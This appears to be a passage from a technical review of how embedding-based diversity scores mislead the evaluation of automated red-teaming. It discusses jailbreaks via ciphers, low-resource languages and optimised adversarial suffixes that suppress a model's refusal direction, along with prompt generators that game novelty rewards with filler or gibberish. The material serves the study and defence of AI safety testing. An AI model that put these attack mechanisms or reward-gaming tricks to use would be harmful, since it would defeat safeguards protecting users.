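| Amharic | 42.0% | 2.1% | 94.0% | 67.9% |
| Swahili | 57.6% | 13.7% | 88.6% | 27.6% |
| Welsh | 8.6% | 13.1% | 93.6% | 34.9% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 3.7% | 6.9% | 88.8% | 7.5% |
| Kabyle | 58.1% | 3.7% | 6.2% | 2.7% |

mUSE was trained on 16 languages, including Spanish and Portuguese but not Galician or Greek. The encoder still gets most Galician sentences right because Galician is close to Spanish and Portuguese. Greek has its own alphabet and shares little vocabulary with the training languages, and accuracy drops almost to zero. Script and borrowed words therefore also matter for cross-lingual encoders when a sentence is in a language they weren't trained on.

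The distilled model had parallel data for Galician and Greek but not for the five languages below them. When Reimers and Gurevych trained a similar student model with 173,000 English–Swahili pairs, its accuracy in Swahili was about 86%. LASER's figure for Kabyle may be too high because its training data included Tatoeba sentences that overlap heavily with the test.

Language coverage has grown since then but is still limited. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026), on extracting translations from old grammar books, warns that multilingual sentence vectors may generalise poorly to unseen and extremely low-resource languages.

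A matching test can't fully predict a diversity score. All the candidates are in one language, so in the simple model the language component gives none of them an advantage, and an encoder with w = 0.5 could match every sentence correctly. This is how LaBSE can have both an error rate of 1.1% and a measurable language bias. A poor result is just as ambiguous, because the encoder may have scattered the unfamiliar sentences, which would raise the diversity score, or given them all nearly the same vector, which would lower it. A tester needs the similarities themselves to tell which happened.

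### What erasing the language signal does

In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (August 2026), Han, Moon and colleagues tested whether subtracting the language component would fix the encoders' failures on low-resource languages, as it should if language bias were the whole problem. They used MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, two encoders that give images and their captions vectors in a shared space. For each of 1,000 images, the encoder had to find the right caption.

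MetaCLIP-2 succeeded for 69.4% of images with English captions, 64.7% with Bengali, 49.4% with Hindi, 44.3% with Telugu, 39.9% with Filipino and 22.1% with Swahili. SigLIP-2 reached 66.1% with English but only 12.4% with Swahili and 5.2% with Telugu.

A linear classifier could identify a caption's language from its vector more than 99% of the time. Han and colleagues used LEACE, which changes the vectors as little as possible while preventing a linear classifier from identifying the language. Classification accuracy fell to chance or below. The average success rate in the five low-resource languages went from 44.1% to 43.0% for MetaCLIP-2 and from 21.7% to 21.6% for SigLIP-2. Removing random directions gave about the same rates.

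Han and colleagues found a much larger effect when they intervened inside the network. These encoders collect a caption's meaning in the state at one position, usually an end marker. Replacing that state, three layers before the final projection, with the one from the English version of the same caption raised MetaCLIP-2's success rate in Swahili from 22.1% to 69.1%. Using the state from a random English caption made results worse than leaving the Swahili state in place, so the improvement depended on the caption's content and not just its language. The encoder had evidently lost some of the Swahili caption's meaning as it passed through the layers, and subtracting a language direction at the end couldn't restore it.

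Han and colleagues ruled out only linear erasure, and they list text-only encoders as future work. Their test was also unlikely to show a change in caption matching, because they scored each language separately, so all the candidate captions for an image were in the same language. A component that every Swahili caption shares barely affects which Swahili caption ranks first. In a diversity score for a mixed-language set, the same component has its full effect. With w = 0.3, removing it would cut the Vendi score of ten translations from 3.2 to 1, even if caption matching didn't change. Their result is therefore good evidence that erasure doesn't improve how well an encoder represents Swahili, but weak evidence about how erasure would affect language bias in a diversity score.

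Lin and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result for text. Removing language directions raised LLaMA-2-7B's matching score across about 200 languages in FLORES from 25.4 to 49.4 out of 100, while removing random directions left it at 24.9. They intervened in many layers, so later layers could compute with corrected values, whereas Han and colleagues erased the signal only at the output. The starting points also differ, because LLaMA-2-7B had no training to align sentences. On a separate matching test for four major languages (German, French, Russian and Chinese), the score rose from 44.3 to 97.1. The correction was thus nearly complete where the model had plenty of training text, but the score on the broader set reached only about half of the maximum. Both studies fit the view that erasure can remove a language offset but can't add meaning that the model never extracted.

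An encoder with partial coverage will typically have both problems. Suppose a request is translated into ten languages, and the encoder supports six of them. If those six translations have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the other four have a similarity of 0.2 to every other translation, the Vendi score is 4.2 for a single request. Most of the excess over 1 comes from the four unsupported languages. The target model's refusals may well be weak in these languages too, since both models lack training text in them, but the score doesn't measure that. GPT-4's refusals were poor in Scottish Gaelic, for example, even though LaBSE aligns that language well.

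The table gives the scores of one request in ten languages, with similarities assumed for illustration.

| Encoder | Assumed similarities | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-centred, all scripts in the vocabulary | 0.2 for every pair | 0.80 | 8.8 | Much too high as a count of attacks |
| English-centred, four languages in missing scripts | 1 among those four, 0.2 otherwise | 0.69 | 5.3 | Too high, but different requests in the missing scripts would score too low |
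| Cross-lingual, full coverage | 0.9 for every pair | 0.10 | 1.65 | Slightly high as a count of attacks, much too low as a count of languages to test |
| Cross-lingual, six of ten languages covered | 0.9 among those six, 0.2 otherwise | 0.57 | 4.2 | Too high as a count of attacks, by an amount that depends on the encoder's gaps |

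## Optimised gibberish suffixes attached to a readable request

An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that is appended to a request. It tends to look like gibberish because the search usually doesn't optimise for readability. Unlike a cipher, it leaves the request unchanged. A sentence encoder receives "How do I bake bread?" in plain English, followed by perhaps twenty tokens of noise, so the embedding changes only partly.

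### Why repeated searches return different strings

There are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and many of them work. Each search depends partly on chance and is not steered towards the string that an earlier search found. If suffixes were completely random, only about one pair in 80 would share even one token. Real suffixes probably overlap somewhat more, because searches select some tokens more often than others.

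In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 distinct suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests by changing only the random seed. They did this for four open models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model.

Different searches can also converge on similar wording. *FlipJev* (2026), which attacks a model that returns fixed types of decision, reports that the best suffixes from three of four searches were worded as questions.

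### A worked example with mean pooling

Suppose that every token of a request has the same vector r, every token of a suffix has the same vector s, and both vectors have length one. Suppose also that unrelated texts have vectors at right angles. With m request tokens and k suffix tokens, mean pooling gives

v = (m r + k s) / (m + k)

Take two prompts with the same request and unrelated suffixes. Only the request parts overlap, and they contribute m² to the numerator of the cosine. The squared length of each sum is m² + k², so

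cos = m² / (m² + k²)

With 15 request tokens and 20 suffix tokens, the similarity is 225 / 625 = 0.36. With 60 request tokens, it is 3,600 / 4,000 = 0.90. The same suffixes can therefore make a short request look like many different prompts but hardly affect the score of a long one.

The same arithmetic also produces the opposite error. If a tester attaches one suffix to two unrelated requests of 15 tokens each, the suffix parts overlap and raise the similarity from 0 to 400 / 625 = 0.64.

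| Ten prompts, each with a 20-token suffix | Similarity of each pair | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 15-token request, ten suffixes | 0.36 | 0.64 | 7.0 |
| Ten 15-token requests, one suffix | 0.64 | 0.36 | 3.8 |
| One 60-token request, ten suffixes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| Ten 60-token requests, one suffix | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.6 |

When the requests are short, both scores wrongly rate one question with ten different suffixes as more diverse than ten different questions with the same suffix.

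Suffixes can also hide near-duplicates. If two rewordings of the bread question had 15 tokens each and a similarity of 0.8, giving each its own suffix would lower their similarity to 0.8 × 0.36, or about 0.29. Any unrelated text has the same effect in this model, so a program rewarded for diversity could earn that reward by adding filler.

The relevant k is the number of tokens the encoder's own tokenizer produces from the suffix, but testers usually set suffix length in the target model's tokens. If 20 of the target model's tokens become 40 encoder tokens, the similarity for a 15-token request falls from 0.36 to 0.12. Request length matters just as much. "How do I bake bread?" is only six tokens in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so its similarity is 0.08 even with a 20-token suffix.

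### Where real encoders depart from the example

The example assumes that all tokens in a text point in the same direction. If each token pointed at right angles to the others, the formula would be m / (m + k), and the similarities for one request with different suffixes would be 0.43 and 0.75 instead of 0.36 and 0.90. Real encoders probably fall between these two cases.

The similarity floor changes the figures more. Suppose unrelated directions have a similarity of 0.2, the average for single tokens in all-MiniLM-L6-v2. With 15 request tokens, two prompts that share a request but have different suffixes have a similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.76 if they share only the suffix. With gte-large's average of 0.779, these figures rise to 0.92 and 0.95, so the two kinds of set are hard to tell apart.

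Attention also lets the suffix change the vectors of the request's own words before pooling. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) examined this in language models rather than encoders. Inserted tokens reduced the attention weights of the original tokens. Repeated filler caused a small, uniform shift, while an unrelated sentence caused a larger shift in a particular direction. A suffix of varied tokens may act more like the unrelated sentence, but the experiment didn't include one.

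A suffix's effect on an embedding can depend on which tokens it contains, not only on how many. When Chen and colleagues inserted ordinary tokens into texts, sentence-t5-base's score on one search benchmark went from 28.6 to 28.5, but inserting sticky tokens cut it to 13.7. The larger encoder UAE-Large-V1 stayed at about 37.7 with either kind. A suffix that happened to contain several sticky tokens could therefore dominate the vector in one encoder and have little effect in another.

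Some encoders, such as bge-base-en-v1.5, use the start marker's vector as the embedding. In these encoders, the suffix can affect the embedding only through attention, so the proportion of 15 to 20 has no direct effect. When the suffix follows a long role-play prompt, truncation can remove it.

### How far appended nonsense moves a vector

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) measured a similar case. They inserted Lorem Ipsum, a mock-Latin placeholder text, into essays, reviews, medical papers and other documents, then compared each altered document with the original. The table gives the average similarity when filler made up 20% of the text, with the encoders grouped by how they represent word position.

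| Position method | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (a vector for each position) | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary (rotates token vectors according to position) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi (adjusts attention according to distance) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

For four parts original text and one part filler, the pooling example predicts 4 / √17 = 0.97, wherever the filler goes. Two of the three figures for filler at the end are close to that. The agreement may be partly luck, because the same calculation with a floor of 0.7 gives 0.99. Lee and colleagues also truncated overlong documents at the end, so the encoder may never have received some of the filler placed there.

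A comparison with the original also understates the distance between two altered prompts. In the pooling example, if each altered prompt has a similarity of x to the original and the suffixes are unrelated, the two have a similarity of x² to each other. A value of 0.963 becomes 0.93, which still looks like a near-duplicate. For the 15-token request, x is 0.6 and x² is 0.36, but that suffix is longer than the request, while the longest filler in the experiment was only as long as the original document. Applying the results to short red-team prompts therefore requires extrapolation. Lorem Ipsum is also common on the web, so encoders may handle it differently from a string that was not in their training data.

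Lee and colleagues also tested whether a document's vector is roughly a weighted sum of its sentence vectors, as the pooling example assumes. The best weighted sum accounted for 87.6% of the variance on average, which supports the assumption, although the researchers fitted the weights to each document separately. Earlier sentences tended to get larger weights, even after the researchers shuffled the sentences, but the correlation between position and weight was weak (−0.08 to −0.13).

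*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found a similar tendency in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one dataset, the full text had a similarity of 0.87 to its beginning, 0.75 to its middle and 0.73 to its end. On another, the full text was more similar to its end than to its middle. Some of this could be because writers tend to introduce their subject first. The shuffled documents rule out that explanation for Lee and colleagues' result.

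A suffix comes last, so it may affect the embedding less than its length suggests. If each suffix token had half the weight of a request token, the same 15-token request with two different suffixes would give a similarity of 0.69 instead of 0.36, and two different requests with the same suffix would give 0.31 instead of 0.64. The scores would then rank the two sets of short requests correctly. Whether suffixes raise or lower a diversity score therefore depends on the encoder as well as the lengths.

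### Whether different suffixes work in the same way

Under the working standard, ten suffixes on one request count as one attack only if they use the same strategy. Reading the gibberish doesn't reveal whether they do, so the evidence has to come from inside the target model.

Researchers find a model's refusal direction by averaging its internal activity over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a test on a small Qwen model with 128 harmful requests. Activity along this direction was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random strings attached. With an optimised suffix of the same length, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The test covered only one suffix, so it couldn't show whether others work the same way.

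Ball and colleagues extended the analysis to their 10,000 suffixes per model. For each prompt they calculated

push = a · v − a′ · v

where v is the refusal direction and a and a′ are the model's activity without and with the suffix. They then tried each suffix on requests other than the one it came from. In all four models, a larger push went with more successes. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by between about 4 and 35, depending on the model. The weakest suffixes barely reduced activity along the refusal direction.

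They also tested whether a suffix that works on one request is more likely to work on another with a similar embedding. Similarity measured with all-mpnet-base-v2 explained at most 0.6% of the variation in success, so an encoder's distance between two requests is a poor guide to whether one suffix works on both.

When two prompts shift a model's activations in the same direction, that is only moderate evidence that they use the same strategy. Any prompt that stops a model from refusing is likely to reduce activity along the refusal direction, whether it uses gibberish or a story about a baker. The models were also small (1 to 13 billion parameters) and mostly old.

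Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif provide stronger evidence in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) because they intervened in the model. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Google's Gemma2-2B, each optimised for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the model's answer in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts, nearly all the attacks failed. They also copied the attention output at those positions from successful prompts into failed ones, which restored the attack in most cases.

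They also measured what share of the attention output at the last of these positions came from the suffix. If Y is the total output and Yₛ is the part from the suffix, the share is

(Yₛ · Y) / ‖Y‖²

For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 0) and everything else contributes (0, 1), the total is (3, 1) and the suffix's share is 9 / 10. Optimised suffixes had shares more than 1.5 times those of other appended text, including random strings, harmless instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. The suffixes that worked on the most requests had the largest shares. This suggests that optimised suffixes, at least those found by the same search method, GCG, share a mechanism that random gibberish lacks.

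Evidence across models is more mixed. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) compared which internal features (recurring patterns of activity) different suffixes activate most strongly, using the Jaccard index, the number of features two sets share divided by the number in either. Suffixes from different source models averaged 0.36, compared with 0.09 for random text. But overlapping features evidently don't guarantee that a suffix works on other models. GCG suffixes had a median success rate of 55% on the model they came from and 8.75% on others. For suffixes from BEAST, another search method, the medians were 19.35% and 15.25%.

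Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found in *From Stories to Features* that GCG suffixes shifted safety-related features towards their opposites. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was in a feature they call "ciphered-request fulfillment", which hints at an overlap between suffixes and coded prompts. But they compared group averages, so individual suffixes could differ. *MechAudit-40* (2026) cautions more generally that large internal shifts can also accompany harmless changes to a prompt, so a shift alone doesn't show that an attack succeeded.

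In *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) sampled many suffixes from one learned distribution and inferred a "shared adversarial structure" from their success on other models. These results suggest that suffixes have learnable patterns in common, but don't show that they share a strategy.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) noticed that prompts with good scores on traditional diversity metrics often relied on a few tactics. They compared this to gradient-based searches that find "a narrow set of suffixes". The comparison is qualitative, and Ball and colleagues' thousands of distinct strings show that such suffixes can have varied tokens.

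On this evidence, testers can reasonably count suffixes from one search method as one strategy, particularly since a readability filter can block most of them regardless of their tokens. They still need to record results for each suffix, because success rates vary widely. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiment, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, but the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A diversity score can't replace that record, because a random string may move a prompt's vector as far as an optimised suffix does without affecting the target model's refusals.

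## What happens when a search is rewarded for a high diversity score

In the cases so far, the prompts existed before anyone computed the score, so a few ciphertexts could make the score misleading but the score couldn't affect which prompts were in the set. It can when developers use reinforcement learning to train a prompt generator on the score. The generator writes a prompt, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to write prompts like those that earned high rewards. If the reward includes an embedding diversity score, training reinforces anything that moves a prompt's vector, whether it's a new attack strategy, a new topic or a few nonsense words. Nonsense words are often the easiest of these to produce.

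Researchers reward diversity because a generator trained only on success tends to repeat whatever worked. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this narrowing in a 14-billion-parameter generator that wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests. In three training runs, the average distance between the eight prompts for a request fell to 61% to 63% of its original value, while the generator's first-attempt success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The reward did not depend on diversity, so training did not encourage inflated distances.

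### The reward term by term

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, put novelty into the reward. Their generator receives an instruction z and writes a prompt x, and the target model gives an answer y. For a single prompt, the reward is

R(y) − β log[π(x|z) / π₀(x|z)] − λ₁ log π(x|z) + λ₂ B₁(x) + λ₃ B₂(x)

- R(y) is the probability, according to a classifier, that the target model's answer is toxic.
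- The β term penalises drift from the original language model. π is the probability that the generator now gives to the prompt, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. Hong and colleagues describe this term as a way to keep the text natural, and they set β to 0.001.
- The λ₁ term is an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for being random. Its weight is 0.01.
- B₁ is minus the Self-BLEU word overlap between x and earlier prompts, with a weight of 1.
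- B₂ is minus the cosine similarity between the vector of x and the vectors of earlier prompts, also with a weight of 1.

As printed, B₂ sums over all earlier prompts and divides by the squares of the vector lengths, the same slip as in *PLAGUE*. In practice it is presumably an average, because Hong and colleagues say both novelty terms are bounded.

Because the terms are added together, a prompt can earn reward for novelty without succeeding. In a made-up example, a readable prompt succeeds with a toxicity score of 0.9, a word overlap of 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.6 to earlier prompts. Without the β and λ₁ terms, its reward is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. A random string with a toxicity score of 0, no overlap and an average similarity of 0.1 gets −0.1, a higher reward than the successful attack.

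The entropy bonus could widen the gap. A generator that picks 20 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 gives each string a log probability of about −216. The formula as written then gives a bonus of 2.2, which is more than the toxicity term's maximum. If the software averages over tokens, the bonus is at most 0.11. The averaged version fits the published tests better, because the share of toxic answers dropped considerably only when Hong and colleagues raised the bonus's weight to 1.0.

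### The purpose of the gibberish penalty

Hong and colleagues added one more term in some experiments:

G(x) = −P(x is gibberish)

The probability comes from a public classifier, autonlp-Gibberish-Detector-492513457, which distinguishes clean text from three grades of gibberish: random letters, strings of unrelated words, and sentences with bad grammar. Hong and colleagues describe using the penalty in their instruction-following experiments, and they kept the same setup for a test against Meta's LLaMA2-7b-chat. They also applied the penalty to the baseline without novelty rewards. They mention no penalty for their other task, in which the generator added a few words to the opening of a film review.

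They wanted to simulate users giving instructions, so the prompts had to look like natural human writing. They found the penalty easy to satisfy, and most of the text from every method was readable. In the example above, the penalty would lower the random string's reward from −0.1 to about −1.1, so it does protect against this shortcut. But they do not report that the generator had been using nonsense to earn novelty rewards, so the penalty isn't evidence that anyone had seen this happen.

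Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, used the same classifier as a constraint, with a threshold of 0.1 for the probability that a prompt is not clean. A multiplier on the violation grows while the generator's prompts exceed the threshold and shrinks once they fall below it, so making clean text even cleaner gains little. Their stated reason, similar to Hong and colleagues', is that prompts should remain comprehensible.

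When Zhao and colleagues turned the constraint back into an ordinary reward, the average distance changed only from 0.391 to 0.385 and the success rate from 0.686 to 0.681. This shows that it matters little whether the term is a constraint or a reward. The comparison can't show what the term prevents, because both versions discouraged gibberish.

The classifier also doesn't catch everything. Zhao and colleagues reran the curiosity method with its gibberish penalty, and several of the sample prompts they print run words together without spaces. Their reward used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose tokenizer breaks such words into unfamiliar fragments. The samples are too few to show that the generator learned to do this because it raised the novelty reward.

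### Repeating one outlier

Zhao and colleagues identified another weakness, which affects any reward based on average distance to all earlier prompts. Suppose the generator writes an unusual prompt after t earlier ones. If it then writes the same prompt again, the average similarity hardly changes, because the first copy is only one of t + 1 earlier prompts. Zhao and colleagues show that the reward falls by at most about 2 / (t + 1), which is 0.0002 when t is 10,000.

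For example, take a history of 10,000 readable prompts and a random string with a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. After r copies of the string have joined the history, the average similarity of one more copy is

(1,000 + r) / (10,000 + r)

Suppose a new readable prompt has a similarity of 0.4 to the other readable prompts and 0.1 to the string. Its average similarity is

(4,000 + 0.1r) / (10,000 + r)

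The novelty reward is higher for repeating the string than for writing a new readable prompt until r reaches about 3,333, when the two rewards are equal.

Zhao and colleagues therefore average over only the 16 most similar earlier prompts. After 16 copies of the string, another copy has a similarity of 1 to all 16 and gets the lowest possible reward. If a generator instead writes a fresh random string each time, the reward soon falls if the encoder puts all such strings close together, but every new string still looks novel if the encoder scatters them.

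In a test of the two rules, averaging over the whole history produced a higher mean pairwise distance than using 16 neighbours (0.411 against 0.391), but lower values on the three other diversity measures, including a rescaled Vendi score (0.117 against 0.123). The differences were small, and some were within the variation between runs, but the pattern is what we would expect if training on a score improves that score more than it improves variety.

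### Filler text and OpenAI's length penalty

Beutel and colleagues report directly that a generator could exploit a diversity reward. They trained generators about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo. Each generator received a goal and an example attack, then made a series of attempts. The reward for an attempt is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_example measures similarity to the example attack and applies only to the first attempt. R_diversity applies to later attempts and is based on one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt in the series. Multiplying the terms removes the shortcut in the additive reward, because a failed attempt gets almost no reward however novel it is.

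Multiplication doesn't stop a generator from padding an attack that works. Beutel and colleagues found that the generator could easily increase diversity by adding arbitrary text, as we would expect from the pooling example for suffixes. They considered the padded attacks less meaningfully different, and they preferred short, simple attacks because real people are more likely to come across them. They give no figures for the effect. They also don't describe the added text, which may have been readable filler instead of gibberish.

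Their response was a length penalty. With f as the fraction of the way from a length of 100 to a length of 200, limited to between 0 and 1, it is approximately

R_length = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(10(f − 0.5)))

This gives a multiplier of about 1 for attacks up to 100 long, 0.75 at 150 and about 0.5 from 200 upwards. (Beutel and colleagues don't state the unit.) Filler that takes a short attack past 200 is therefore worth adding only if it roughly doubles the product of the other terms. However, there is almost no penalty for filler up to 100, and the penalty stops growing past 200. A generator can also avoid the length penalty by replacing readable words with odd ones of the same length.

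A diversity reward doesn't always lead to padding. Zhao and colleagues capped prompts at 50 tokens and found that they became shorter during training.

### The jailbreak results

Beutel and colleagues compared six methods of making GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe text. Style diversity in the table is the distance between the vectors after they removed the goal from each one, using a method described below.

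| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity baseline | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goal-specific and example rewards | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, with several attempts and a diversity reward | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with a style diversity reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

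The untrained model wrote the most varied prompts, but almost none worked. A model trained only for success wrote nearly the same prompt every time. Even the better methods had trouble meeting their goals. When Beutel and colleagues counted only answers that met the specific goal, the success rate fell to 3% for the multi-attempt methods and 1% for the curiosity baseline. The generators had mostly learned to trigger the general safety classifier.

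Beutel and colleagues write that the curiosity baseline seemed highly diverse by their metrics but that its attacks were "fairly uniform to the human eye". The table only partly supports this, since the baseline's score of 0.08 is four times that of training for success alone but lower than that of every other method. The score is therefore mostly consistent with the human impression, so the remark is weak evidence that the score was inflated.

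The printed samples are more informative. The curiosity baseline produced code-like fragments joined by underscores that were almost the same for different goals, while the generator trained only for success repeated an ordinary English question. Both had the length penalty, but the description of the curiosity baseline doesn't mention a gibberish penalty. The novelty terms may well have pushed the generator towards code-like text. But there are only a few samples, and the success rate varied so much between training runs (69% ± 42 points) that another run might have produced quite different text.

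The fragments could have earned a novelty reward despite being so alike, because the baseline compared each prompt with those from the last ten batches. A generator can score well on that comparison if its prompts all change together during training, even if they are nearly identical at any one time. Hong and colleagues measured diversity over successful prompts from all of training, which counts such changes as variety, while Beutel and colleagues tested the finished generator with random sampling turned off. This difference may explain why the method looked diverse in the first study and uniform in the second.

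### Removing the goal from the vector

Because the attacks tended to rely on a few tactics whatever the goal, Beutel and colleagues tried to remove the goal from each vector and reward differences in what was left, the style. They encoded all the example attacks in a training batch with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. They then used a standard procedure, QR decomposition, to find perpendicular directions that together span those vectors. With the directions as the columns of a matrix Q, the calculation is

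P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ

v_style = v − vP

The product vP is the part of v that lies along the goal directions. Subtracting it from v leaves the part at right angles to all of those directions.

Suppose an encoder used four numbers, the first two for the topics of bread and trains and the last two for asking directly and telling a story. Three prompts might then have these vectors:

| Prompt | Full vector | After removing the goal |
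|---|---|---|
| Bread, direct | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0) |
| Bread, story | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0, 0.6) |
| Trains, story | (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0, 0.6) |

The two bread prompts have a similarity of 0.64 before the subtraction and 0 after it. The similarity of the two stories rises from 0.36 to 1. The generator now gets a reward for changing the method but not for changing only the topic.

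With real encoders, the separation is less clean. The goal directions come from example attacks, which have their own style, so subtracting those directions also removes some style. Training on the style score still raised style diversity, from 0.38 to 0.48 in the jailbreak test and from 0.50 to 0.62 in a test of prompt injection (hiding instructions in web pages or other material that the target model reads). Beutel and colleagues found the injection attacks visibly more varied, but in several of the printed samples, much of the variation is a chatty remark added at the end. The length penalty may therefore not have removed all the readable filler.

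The projection probably doesn't help with unreadable text, though Beutel and colleagues didn't test it on ciphers or gibberish. The subtraction can remove a goal only if the encoder has recovered that goal from the text. Suppose the bread question is encoded in Base64 twice, once as it stands and once with a leading space. If the encoder recovers nothing about bread from either version, both vectors have almost nothing along the goal directions, so the subtraction barely changes them and what remains reflects surface form. If the encoder also places the two versions far apart, the second earns nearly the full style reward, although it makes the same request by the same method.

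The similarity floor could make this worse. The one-shot prompts cover many goals but are only 0.24 apart on average, which suggests that text-embedding-ada-002 has a high floor. If so, the example attacks share a direction with all other texts, and the projection removes most of it. That would help explain why style diversity is 2.5 to 3.4 times as high as overall diversity in every row of the results. Two unreadable strings may have little in common apart from this direction, so removing it would make them look even more different.

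### Comparison with random noise, and later reports

The noisy-TV problem is a well-known parallel in reinforcement learning. An agent rewarded for observing things it can't predict may stay in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. Similarly, a prompt generator rewarded for distance can keep producing random strings if the encoder keeps placing them far apart. However, the curious agent's novelty reward depends on its own predictions, whereas Hong and colleagues measure novelty by comparing each prompt with earlier prompts through a fixed encoder. The generator also gets no success reward when its random strings don't work as attacks.

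No report from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure a generator drifting into nonsense, code or other languages because of an embedding diversity reward. Such drift could easily go unreported or appear only in an appendix of samples. The run-together words in Zhao and colleagues' samples are a mild example. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding a diversity reward made training less stable. Some runs improved in both diversity and success on unfamiliar goals, but others collapsed into very poor generators, which may not have written gibberish.

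The small number of reports may also reflect the generators researchers used. Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model that can barely write Swahili or Base64. Current models can often write both. If the novelty reward used an English-centred encoder, a current model could earn a high reward by restating an old request in a new language or code, and a capable target model might still understand it. A gibberish detector trained on English might block some of these prompts, but it would then also block translations that a tester wants to try.

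Some later systems still use the original terms. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) penalises a generator for both word overlap and cosine similarity, and its printed formula has the same squared lengths. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that pursuing embedding diversity doesn't necessarily produce variety in attack style or type of risk, and it bases its reward on those categories instead. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) sought diversity by training one attacker against many different defenders that learned alongside it. An attack that worked on one defender might fail on another or stop working as the defenders improved, so the attacker had to find new ones. Automated checks gave invalid attacks a reward of zero and sometimes limited attack length.

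## Ways to correct or check the score

The most direct correction is to decode every coded prompt and translate every foreign-language prompt into English, then compute the diversity score with the usual formula. Ten codings of the bread question become ten copies of the same sentence, so mean pairwise distance falls from 0.9 to 0. The Vendi score falls from 9.6 to 1, which is the right count under the working standard.

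### Decoding and translating first

The tester can often embed the original request instead of decoding the variant. If a program made the variants, its log probably contains the original. This also works for adversarial suffixes, because the software that appends a suffix can record where the request ends.

When people or a trained generator write the prompts, software first has to recognise the code. For a Caesar cipher, it can try all 25 shifts and keep the one that gives the most English words. Base64 is easy to reverse but hard to recognise in short texts, because some ordinary words are also valid Base64, such as "bake", which decodes to an "m" followed by two unreadable bytes. A decoder should keep its output only if it is more readable than the input.

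No study seems to have measured how decoding changes a diversity score. The closest evidence is a test by Ahmed and colleagues, in which an embedding-based classifier missed most harmful Base64 prompts until software decoded them. Decoding mistakes don't change the score very much. If nine of the ten codings decode correctly and the tenth stays in code, with a similarity of 0.1 to the others, the Vendi score is 1.38.

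Translation is less exact. Ten translations of one question will become slightly different sentences when translated into English, and at a pairwise similarity of 0.95 their Vendi score would be 1.33. Mistranslation is the larger risk, because translation software tends to be weakest in the same low-resource languages as the encoder. A bad translation can turn the bread question into a different one, which then counts as a new topic.

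Decoding and translating prompts also removes differences that matter, because a score computed from English translations doesn't reflect whether any prompts were in Zulu. The tester should therefore report a second count, of surface forms. A plain tally gives rare forms too much weight, since one prompt in Morse code would add as much as fifty in Zulu. The Vendi score can give a better count because it accepts any suitable similarity function. If similarity is 1 for prompts in the same form and 0 otherwise, the score is the exponential of the entropy of the forms' shares. A set with 70 prompts in English and 10 each in Welsh, Zulu and Base64 contains four forms, but its effective number of forms is 2.6.

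A table can show which requests the tester tried in which forms. The two counts don't include this information. The table would have a row for each request, a column for each form and the target model's response in each cell. It takes more work to read than a single number, but a spreadsheet can easily hold a few hundred requests.

### Scoring each language or code separately

A tester who can't decode or translate reliably can sort the prompts by language or code, compute the score within each group, and list the results next to the group sizes. This leaves out the mixed pairs, which inflated the score in the earlier set of 62 plain and 38 coded prompts. The single distance of 0.59 is replaced by 0.40 for the plain group and 0.10 for the coded group. If the encoder scatters coded text, however, the coded group gets 0.90, and separating the groups doesn't make that figure more meaningful.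 Subtracting the language component from each vector, as described earlier, keeps the mixed pairs and tries to make them comparable.

Scoring each group separately also misses repetition across groups. Suppose a set contains ten unrelated questions, each in ten languages. Its 100 prompts form 4,950 pairs, and 4,500 of them combine two languages, so the group scores leave out 91% of the comparisons. Each language group might have a Vendi score of 9.6. Adding these scores would give 96, although the set has only ten distinct requests, so group scores should be listed rather than added.

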